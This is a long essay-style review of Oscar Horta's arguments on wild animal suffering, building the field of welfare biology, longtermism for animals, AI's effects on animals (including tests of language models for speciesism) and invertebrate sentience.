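On the podcast, Horta advised against discussing wild animals in the abstract. He disliked the word "intervention" and preferred "helping", "reducing the suffering" or "improving the situation of animals". He also recommended asking about particular cases. Again relying on anecdotal evidence, he said that people who are reluctant to change the situation of wild animals in general will agree to vaccinate them against a coronavirus that harms them and might spread to humans, rescue them from a fire or flood, and care for orphans in a rescue centre.

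His audiences seem to accept the general principle about speciesism but resist its implications, while with wild animals they resist the general idea but accept the examples. One explanation is that listeners sacrifice nothing when an orphaned animal is rescued, but a good deal when they give up meat. Another is that Horta advised choosing the least controversial examples, and someone can agree to all of them and still object, without contradiction, to changing a whole ecosystem. Harris mentioned an online experiment by Animal Charity Evaluators which suggested that people have several distinct attitudes to reducing wild animal suffering, rather than simply being for or against it. Horta said he would have been very surprised by any other result.

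Harris also asked whether advocates should talk to the public about this at all. He described "The Vegan Blind Spot", a video by the YouTuber Humane Hancock with about 14,000 views. Harris thought it put the arguments well, but many of the comments were very negative. One of the most popular, from someone Harris knew was vegan, concluded that the extinction of species reduces overall suffering. Another asked in disbelief whether Hancock had just proposed birth control for tigers.

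Horta answered that different audiences need different messages. With the general public, advocates should stick to uncontroversial kinds of help, especially those that people already provide, or they may do more harm than good. They can discuss the subject in more depth with people who have thought about animals for a long time. Outsiders may overhear, but it can be worth giving a few of them a bad impression to reach a larger number of people who are ready to listen.

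This division doesn't fully address the comments Harris described. At least one critic was a vegan, and so roughly part of the audience Horta considers better prepared. The remark about extinction wasn't a simple misunderstanding either, since the argument from early death implies that a species' disappearance might well reduce suffering. Starting with rescued orphans postpones that question, but someone who becomes interested will eventually reach it.

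### The survey of scientists

Horta had somewhat firmer evidence about scientists. He was on the three-person team behind Animal Ethics' *Surveying attitudes toward helping wild animals among scientists and students* (2020). Between October 2018 and June 2019, they emailed 3,905 scholars in biology, ecology, veterinary science and related fields, and received 111 completed questionnaires. They also received 226 from students in 24 countries, whom they reached through volunteers at universities.

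The questionnaire described three imaginary research projects. One would develop a vaccine against a painful disease in a wild population, another would study how cities could reduce harm to the animals living in them, and the third would look for ways to help animals survive extreme weather. The populations in the vaccine and weather projects were not threatened, so conservation could not be the reason for helping them. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether each project would produce important and useful knowledge and whether others would support it. Scholars rated the likely support from colleagues and university departments, while students rated the likely support from fellow students and professors.

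Favourable answers ranged from over 60% to over 90%, depending on the question. The urban project did best on almost every measure, but respondents thought university departments were most likely to support the extreme weather project. When asked about obstacles, they mostly named a lack of funding, followed by technical problems and bureaucracy. Fewer objected to intervening in nature or thought the animals' wellbeing was irrelevant.

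Only 2.8% of the scholars replied, and Animal Ethics acknowledges that they were probably more sympathetic than most. The team tried to correct for this by asking what colleagues would support, but the same respondents were guessing at the answer. Almost a quarter of the replies from scholars came from Colombia, and only ten came from the United States. The team had also picked the three projects because they looked promising in earlier interviews with experts. Scientists may also think a study would be useful without wanting anyone to act on it. The survey shows that Animal Ethics could find scientists in many countries who were willing to consider such research, but not what proportion of biologists would.

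### Building a field

Horta wants academics to lead research in welfare biology, because policymakers listen to scientists and scientists pay little attention to work done outside universities. He worried that if independent researchers developed the field, academics might regard it as discredited. He advised would-be researchers to publish in prestigious journals, including ecology journals, where he expected papers on animal welfare to be harder to get accepted.

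To learn how to build such a field, Animal Ethics had studied how three others began, and Horta found the results disappointing. Few scientists were interested in animal welfare science at first, but public pressure led to political action, which brought money. Conservation biology had both committed scientists and a lot of outside support. In cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds, scientists wrote books and held conferences but failed to show the public why their work mattered. Horta concluded that there is no single way to build a field. The comparison gives some reason to seek support outside universities, as Animal Ethics does with its educational work, but three cases are too few to settle much.

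Horta was willing to begin with uncontroversial examples, but he refused to present welfare biology as consistent with conservationist ideals, which he rejects. Doing so could win support sooner, but in his view a field established on those terms might later be less likely to support changing ecosystems for the animals' sake.

Wild Animal Initiative was more interested in working with conservationists. Graham, then its executive director, held a joint session with Horta at the EA Student Summit in 2020, *Outlook on the emerging field of wild animal welfare research*, and encouraged students to work in neighbouring communities, including conservation. One example was the American Bird Conservancy, which doesn't consider itself a wild animal welfare group but had helped to pass a New York City bill requiring bird-safe glass in new buildings. Graham and Horta don't strictly disagree, since people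 can work with conservationists without sharing their aims. But on the podcast Horta doubted that a job at a private conservation organisation would be worth the time. He was much keener on government bodies, where a single sympathetic official might influence policy.

At the summit, Horta distinguished between the kinds of help that would reduce suffering most under ideal conditions and those most likely to develop the field now. He recommended the second kind, naming the same three areas as in the survey, with public campaigns to follow later.

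This approach made it hard to raise money. Horta told Harris that Animal Ethics had about five part-time staff and relied on volunteers, including himself. It had published a review of research on how fires harm animals, which he considered a useful step towards practical help. He complained that effective altruists interested in setting priorities tend to find such work unimportant and would prefer "aggregate estimations of suffering". He admitted that his organisation was sometimes tempted to produce such estimates just to get funding.

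The donors have a point, because nobody knows whether suffering outweighs enjoyment in most wild populations, and some of the most ambitious proposals, including Horta's own about elephants, depend on the answer. Horta agreed that such questions are the most foundational in welfare biology. But he thought the field should first study whatever topics would attract scientists, who might one day be able to answer them.

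At the 2024 Animal and Vegan Advocacy Summit, Horta gave an overview of wild animal suffering and the efforts to address it. Animal Ethics' *A new talk at the Animal and Vegan Advocacy Summit* (2024) says that only a handful of organisations work on wild animal welfare and calls their resources "grossly insufficient". It suggests that other animal groups include wild animals in their educational materials, research and policy work. Animal Ethics itself was concentrating on outreach, hoping that policymakers could later be asked to take a stand.

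### Doubts about tractability

At the Student Summit, someone in the audience asked how tractable helping wild animals was, meaning how much progress extra effort could bring. Horta replied that people have vaccinated wild animals for decades, and that other policies help them by accident. He wanted to dispel the idea that the cause is science fiction. Animal Ethics added in 2024 that humans already intervene in nature all the time, usually for their own benefit or for conservation. These are good answers to people who think that wild animals are beyond help or that we should never interfere, but they don't address the worry that helping some animals may harm others in ways we can't foresee.

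That worry was still common enough five years later that Graham (2025) wrote a long post about it, *If wild animal welfare is intractable, everything is intractable*. Graham's example is bird-safe glass. Collisions with windows may kill over a billion birds a year in North America. A bird that avoids one might live another year or two and then, most likely, be killed by a predator, and we don't know which death is worse. If the glass leads to more birds, they will eat more insects, with further effects that nobody can trace.

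Graham replies that other causes face the same problem and usually ignore it. A charity that improves health in Malawi counts the benefits to people there, but not the effects on the animals they eat or on the wildlife nearby. Work on AI safety could also affect vast numbers of wild animals by changing how people use land. If it is acceptable to consider only the intended beneficiaries, advocates for birds may consider only birds. Advocates for any cause could instead set aside the effects they know nothing about, or put a probability on every effect they can think of. The last option Graham discusses is to look for measures that hardly affect the ecosystem, such as stunning wild-caught fish before slaughter, but most work on global health and AI would also fail that test.

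The argument works against people who care about all animals, judge actions by their consequences and still single out wild animals as a hopeless cause. It doesn't show that bird-safe glass does more good than harm, and a consistent sceptic could conclude that we are equally uncertain about everything. The demand for harmless side effects would also be awkward for Horta's strategy. Graham points out that it would rule out attempts to change the world's attitudes towards animals, because nobody can predict where such a change would lead. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) instead proposes a precautionary approach, meant to reconcile the case for helping with the risks of doing so.

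One commenter on Graham's post said it had not considered another obstacle, that the public might not accept such measures. Graham answered that 22 cities already had rules on bird-safe glass and that California had banned certain rat poisons. Another commenter suspected that people had supported these laws to protect dogs, children and birds of prey, or for conservation. If so, the laws are weak evidence of how much people will do to help wild animals for the animals' own sake, especially the small and unpopular ones that Horta is mostly concerned about.

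## From 2021 to 2026, future animals, AI and conservation

Horta's case for wild animals relies heavily on how many of them there are. In the first of the two Sentience Institute episodes, in 2020, Jamie Harris asked him whether their numbers would last. Harris said that human activity is already shrinking wild populations and that few wild animals may be left centuries from now. If humanity spreads through space, most future lives will probably be those of our descendants or artificial beings. Longtermists, who think influencing the long-run future should be a priority, might then have little reason to work on wild animals.

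Horta agreed that sentient artificial beings will probably outnumber biological ones. But he thought there was still a risk of large-scale wild animal suffering, because people might take animals to other planets or create new forms of life there. He also expected work for wild animals to benefit artificial beings. People who care about wild animals have accepted that minds very different from ours matter, and that we should help even when we didn't cause the suffering. Both attitudes would make a future society more likely to help artificial beings that suffer.

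For the sake of argument, Horta put the probability of large-scale wild animal suffering in the far future at 5% and added two or three percentage points for the benefit to artificial beings. Even then, he said, the cause should get a corresponding share of support, far more than it had. But donors needn't divide their money in proportion to probabilities, and they would want to know what an extra dollar achieves. Horta offered no evidence that concern for animals carries over to machines, and Harris was unsure whether people worried about artificial sentience should work on it directly instead.

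### Longtermism for all sentient beings

In the second episode, Horta said that Animal Ethics had a "hardcore longtermist viewpoint". He also discussed the future in *Making a Stand for Animals* (2022), the English edition of his main book. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, cite four pages of the book to support a longtermism that includes every sentient being.

The University of Oxford announced two talks by Horta for 18 May 2023. The Faculty of Law's listing for *Oscar Horta on Animals and Longtermism* (2023) gives little more than the title, time and place. The Department of Politics and International Relations listed *Oversimplification in population axiology* (2023) for the same afternoon. Population axiology is the study of which populations are better than others. In the abstract, which the Uehiro Oxford Institute also published, Horta objects that philosophers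 compare populations in which everyone is equally well off, look only at net wellbeing, and assume that outcomes are certain.

If ten beings each have a wellbeing of 1, their total is 10. If five have 10 and the other five have −8, the total is the same, but half of them have bad lives. Someone who considers only the first kind of population may overlook the second. Horta thinks this risk is greater for animals, because people combine these simplified models with false beliefs about how well animals live. He wants longtermists to make avoiding such outcomes an important goal.

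Horta and Rozas define longtermism by two premises, that people can influence the long-term future and that what happens then is very important. Neither premise is limited to humans, so anyone who accepts both and thinks that animals matter should care about future animals. In a note, they also endorse strong longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be our highest priority. That view requires much more than the two premises. In particular, its defenders have to show that what advocates do now will have foreseeable effects centuries later.

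The paper describes several ways the future could be worse for animals. Even if people used fewer animals each year than today, the total over a very long time could be far greater. Breeders might use genetic engineering to reduce animals' capacity for pain and then confine them in ways that cause other kinds of suffering. Global warming would make large cold regions habitable. The animals most likely to spread there have many offspring, so by the argument from early death they tend to have the worst lives. The number of suffering animals could therefore rise even if the number of species fell. Horta and Rozas expect the opposite in the oceans, where cold water supports more life, but they give no figures to show which effect would be larger.

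They also discuss animals in space. In 2019 an Israeli lander crashed on the moon with tardigrades aboard, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions. Scientists have considered making Mars habitable and sending microbes to other planets, where sentient animals might eventually evolve. On the podcast 豆腐国际 in 2025, Horta added that space agencies are studying how to farm animals beyond Earth. He thought advocates might be able to stop this now but would find it hard later. Space farming is the more practical issue for advocates to work on, since an agency can decide to grow plants instead. Microbes would probably need an immense time to evolve into anything sentient, if they ever did.

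Horta and Rozas argue that technology might make it unnecessary to use animals, but can also make harmful practices more profitable. Nor do they think we can count on our descendants to be kinder, because moral progress depends on people promoting concern for animals. If everyone relied on progress to happen by itself, it probably wouldn't. This is a good reason not to be complacent, but advocates can't tell from it how much today's work will matter to animals in the distant future.

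### How AI could affect animals

Horta didn't name artificial intelligence when Koeder asked him in 2018 which topics deserved more attention. By 2025 he thought it might be the most discussed of the new topics in animal advocacy. In the March 2026 interview, which Horta and colleagues published in the journal *Confluências*, he called it the most important, saying it would speed up the development of every other technology. He had also directed a documentary, *AI & Animals*, with Alba García Bernal.

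Horta said that AI already makes it possible to build much larger industrial farms. He also said that automation reduces labour costs, so companies could open fish farms in places where they would lose money today.

Horta also argues that people learn from language models, which can spread speciesist attitudes or encourage people to question them. He thinks developers train most current models in speciesist values and that later systems will very probably inherit them. On the podcast, he warned that AI could also make today's attitudes toward animals, or ways of treating them, very hard to change. He thought there was still time to prevent this, and recommended persuading developers to train models to be less speciesist. He told his Chinese hosts that even a symbolic government statement that animal welfare is a concern would be a huge step, partly because it would influence AI policy.

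Horta grants that AI could help animals too. It could speed up work on cultivated meat, replace some animal experiments, suggest new ways of helping animals in the wild, and make advocates more efficient. He doubts cultivated products will completely end the use of animals. When Morgado and Ludolf asked what kind of world he expected, he said everything suggests the harm will continue and may greatly increase, though activism could make the result less bad. He complained that advocates have usually reacted to harms instead of preventing them. He said nobody tried to stop factory farming or industrial fish farming before they arose, and almost nobody is now working to prevent insect farming or the use of AI to exploit more animals.

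Horta didn't discuss in either interview whether AI systems could themselves suffer. In a note to their paper, he and Rozas say that digital beings, if they became sentient, would deserve consideration for the same reasons as animals. They think such beings would be harder to create than new animals made from existing ones, but perhaps easier than living organisms built from scratch.

### Tests of language models

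Researchers have begun to test whether AI models are as speciesist as Horta believes. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements, such as one praising a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. These answers are consistent only if "speciesist" is a neutral description, as Jaquet thinks it should be. The models classified using animals for fur as wrong in 49% of cases, and using them for meat in 28%. Newer models didn't consistently classify more statements as wrong, which counts against the hope that the problem will disappear as models improve.

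In a second study, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models a psychological questionnaire on which higher scores mean more speciesism. The models averaged between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7, while people in an earlier study had averaged about 3.6. But when choosing whom to rescue, the models nearly always saved one human over dogs or pigs, even over 100 of them. They showed no preference between a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities, and five of the seven favoured a more capable chimpanzee over a less capable human. This resembles the preference for certain kinds of minds that Kagan attributes to people. Horta's wide definition can also count that preference as speciesist.

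The models' training data may have included the questionnaire, so their low scores could partly come from reproducing the expected answers. When asked to continue phrases about killing or eating animals, four models mostly complied for pigs, cows and chickens but refused about 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. This is good evidence that models reproduce common Western attitudes, but showing that they make users more speciesist would require measuring users' attitudes before and after they talk to a model.

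In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI models by having them book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. In Seville, for example, the choices included a bullfight, a visit to a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and flamenco. The researchers wrote 13 scenarios and varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, giving 156 trials per model. An agent choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7% of the time, and the two worst about 19%.

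The comparison with chance reflects less badly on the models than it seems to, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the request. A model that books a bullfight for someone who wants an authentic Sevillian spectacle may be trying to help the user rather than showing speciesism, though the harm to the bull is the same. When the researchers told the models that they worked for a company that cares about people, animals and places, the rate of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. So a company that deploys a model can do a lot to change how the model treats animals.

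All the animals in this test were mammals or birds, so it doesn't show how models treat the shrimps and insects that Horta thinks advocates neglect most. There are few other tests. Sentient Futures, a group whose website Horta recommended on the podcast, created AnimalHarmBench to measure the risk that models' answers harm animals, and later revised it to assess how they reason about animal welfare. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark (ANIMA)* describes the benchmark as one of only two public ones for bias against animals and reports that its developers have renamed the revised version ANIMA.

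In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used an early version of ANIMA to test whether training could make a model more compassionate. They trained a small model on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked being a helpful AI system with concern for animals. It scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first model was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text. Its advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

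This result supports Horta's hope that developers can make models less speciesist, but it casts some doubt on his claim that later systems will inherit the values of earlier ones. At least in a small model, later training can undo the effects of earlier training. Speciesist attitudes may be more persistent, since the human writing used to train each new model is full of them. For lock-in to occur, powerful systems, or the people who control them, would have to resist changes that are still fairly easy to make today. Horta didn't explain in either interview how that would happen.

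### Shrimps, insects and research on sentience

In the 2026 interview, Horta said that shrimps are the animals people exploit most and that insects will soon overtake them. The published text gives the number of shrimps killed each year as "25 bilhões", or 25 billion. This is probably a mistranslation of the Spanish "billones", which means trillions. Horta and Rozas had put the number of land vertebrates killed each year at over 80 billion, so 25 billion shrimps couldn't be the largest group. Their estimate for invertebrates, partly based on reports by the research group Rethink Priorities, was up to several tens of trillions, which fits a figure of 25 trillion.

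Farmers raise insects partly for people to eat but mainly as feed for other farmed animals. On the podcast, Horta said that alternative proteins might eventually end animal farming, but that farmed invertebrates are a serious threat to that outcome. He advised Chinese advocates to include invertebrates in their message from the start, using bees, butterflies or dragonflies as examples rather than cockroaches, which people find disgusting.

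How much these numbers matter depends on whether shrimps and insects can feel. In the second Sentience Institute episode, Horta doubted that research on sentience should be a priority. He compared us to ancient Greeks studying astronomy, who could only make informed guesses from rough observations. Until someone explains how consciousness arises, he said, new evidence will hardly change the probabilities people assign to these animals being sentient. He thought it more useful to study when young animals become sentient, though he expected no conclusive results there either. He said Animal Ethics was probably less sceptical than he was.

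In 2026 Horta sounded more positive about research on invertebrate sentience. He called it a problem that scientists had not studied the subject enough and welcomed the growing attention to it. But he didn't say that this research should now get money that would otherwise go to other work, or claim that anyone had solved the underlying problem. Still, the British law on animal sentience that he cited is some evidence against his earlier view. The government extended it to octopuses and crabs after a review of the scientific evidence, so research that falls short of proof can still change policy.

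Horta could take invertebrates seriously while doubting the value of more research, perhaps because there are so many of them. If 25 trillion shrimps each had only a 1% chance of being sentient, we should still expect 250 billion sentient ones, about three times the number of land vertebrates killed each year. A few more studies are unlikely to lower the probability enough to make shrimps unimportant.

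They could matter less if their experiences are much weaker than ours. In the first 2020 episode, Horta argued that we should stop speaking of "moral status" and compare the interests at stake. If a crab is in terrible pain and a pig in mild pain, and we can help only one, we should help the crab, even if pigs can generally feel more intense pain. In *Longtermism and Animals*, Browning and Veit call for research on comparing welfare across species and think longtermists should make it a priority. Horta has a reason to agree, because applying his rule requires some idea of how intense the crab's pain is.

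### Impact, habitats and sovereign animals

On the podcast, Horta told advocates to look for the work with the best impact, rather than settle for any campaign that does some good. When Q, one of the hosts, asked about conflicts between wildlife and farming or indigenous communities, Horta replied that such conflicts probably affect few animals, so advocates should work on something else. He said that in principle we should judge these conflicts as we would if the victims were human, so if we would defend people against a harmful practice that another group's livelihood depended on, we should defend animals against it too.

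Q objected that people want to help the animals they feel for, such as elephants, and that not everyone is a utilitarian. Utilitarians judge actions by the total of good and bad experiences, or of satisfied and frustrated desires, that result. Horta answered that he isn't one. As an egalitarian, he gives special importance to those worst off and rejects a larger total if it leaves some individuals in a terrible state. He argued that an egalitarian, a virtuous person or someone committed to an ethics of care would still want to help as much as possible. He agreed that popular sympathy can make a campaign cheaper to run and should therefore influence the choice.

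Horta is right that caring about impact doesn't make someone a utilitarian. But some of these theories also give some individuals priority over others. Horta said in 2020 that the ethics of care defends partiality towards those closer to us, so a care ethicist might stay with the elephants she knows even if she could help more fish elsewhere. Horta also told Q that if a campaign is very effective, the animals' interests will certainly outweigh those of the people it affects. That may be true when the interests are added up, but an egalitarian should also ask whether the campaign leaves any person worse off than the animals it helps.

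Q then suggested that protecting habitats might be the more practical way to protect many kinds of animals. Horta replied that what helps species and ecosystems can hurt individuals. Conservationists breed animals in captivity. They have also captured wolves, separated them from their families and released them in unfamiliar places. Deer and other prey must then watch for wolves while feeding, so they eat less well and are more stressed.

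Horta gave another reason for doubting that more habitat is always better. Conditions at the edge of an animal's range vary from year to year, and animals that spread there in a good year may all die in the next bad one. If they also have many offspring, a larger habitat may mean many more early deaths. He concluded that habitat conservation is sometimes good for animals and sometimes bad. His example is a good argument against extending habitats into such places without studying the effects. It applies less to protecting a forest where animals already live, which is closer to what Q had asked about.

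The last challenge came from political philosophy. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens of our societies and that wild animals form sovereign communities. Horta had criticised the book in a 2013 paper, arguing that people have obligations to intervene on behalf of wild animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka replied in the same journal, defending the moral importance of membership in bounded communities.

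On the podcast, Horta rejected that idea even for humans. He said he has no reason to care more about someone who lives 100 metres away than about someone in China, and he doesn't want to put borders between other sentient beings. He also doubted that the model describes most wild animals. Elephants may form political communities, but many other animals don't, and they deserve the same respect. He said we should avoid harming animals and help them, whether they are domesticated, live near us or live in the wilderness.

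His second objection is stronger. A supporter of *Zoopolis* can agree that everyone matters equally and still think that communities should run their own affairs, as many people think about foreign countries. But that reason for not intervening assumes a community that can look after its members, and young cod have no such community. In *Zoopolis*, sovereignty is also meant to stop humans from taking over the places where wild animals live. Horta's reply mostly doesn't apply to that purpose, and since he thinks habitat conservation can be bad for animals, he may not want to give them the same protection.
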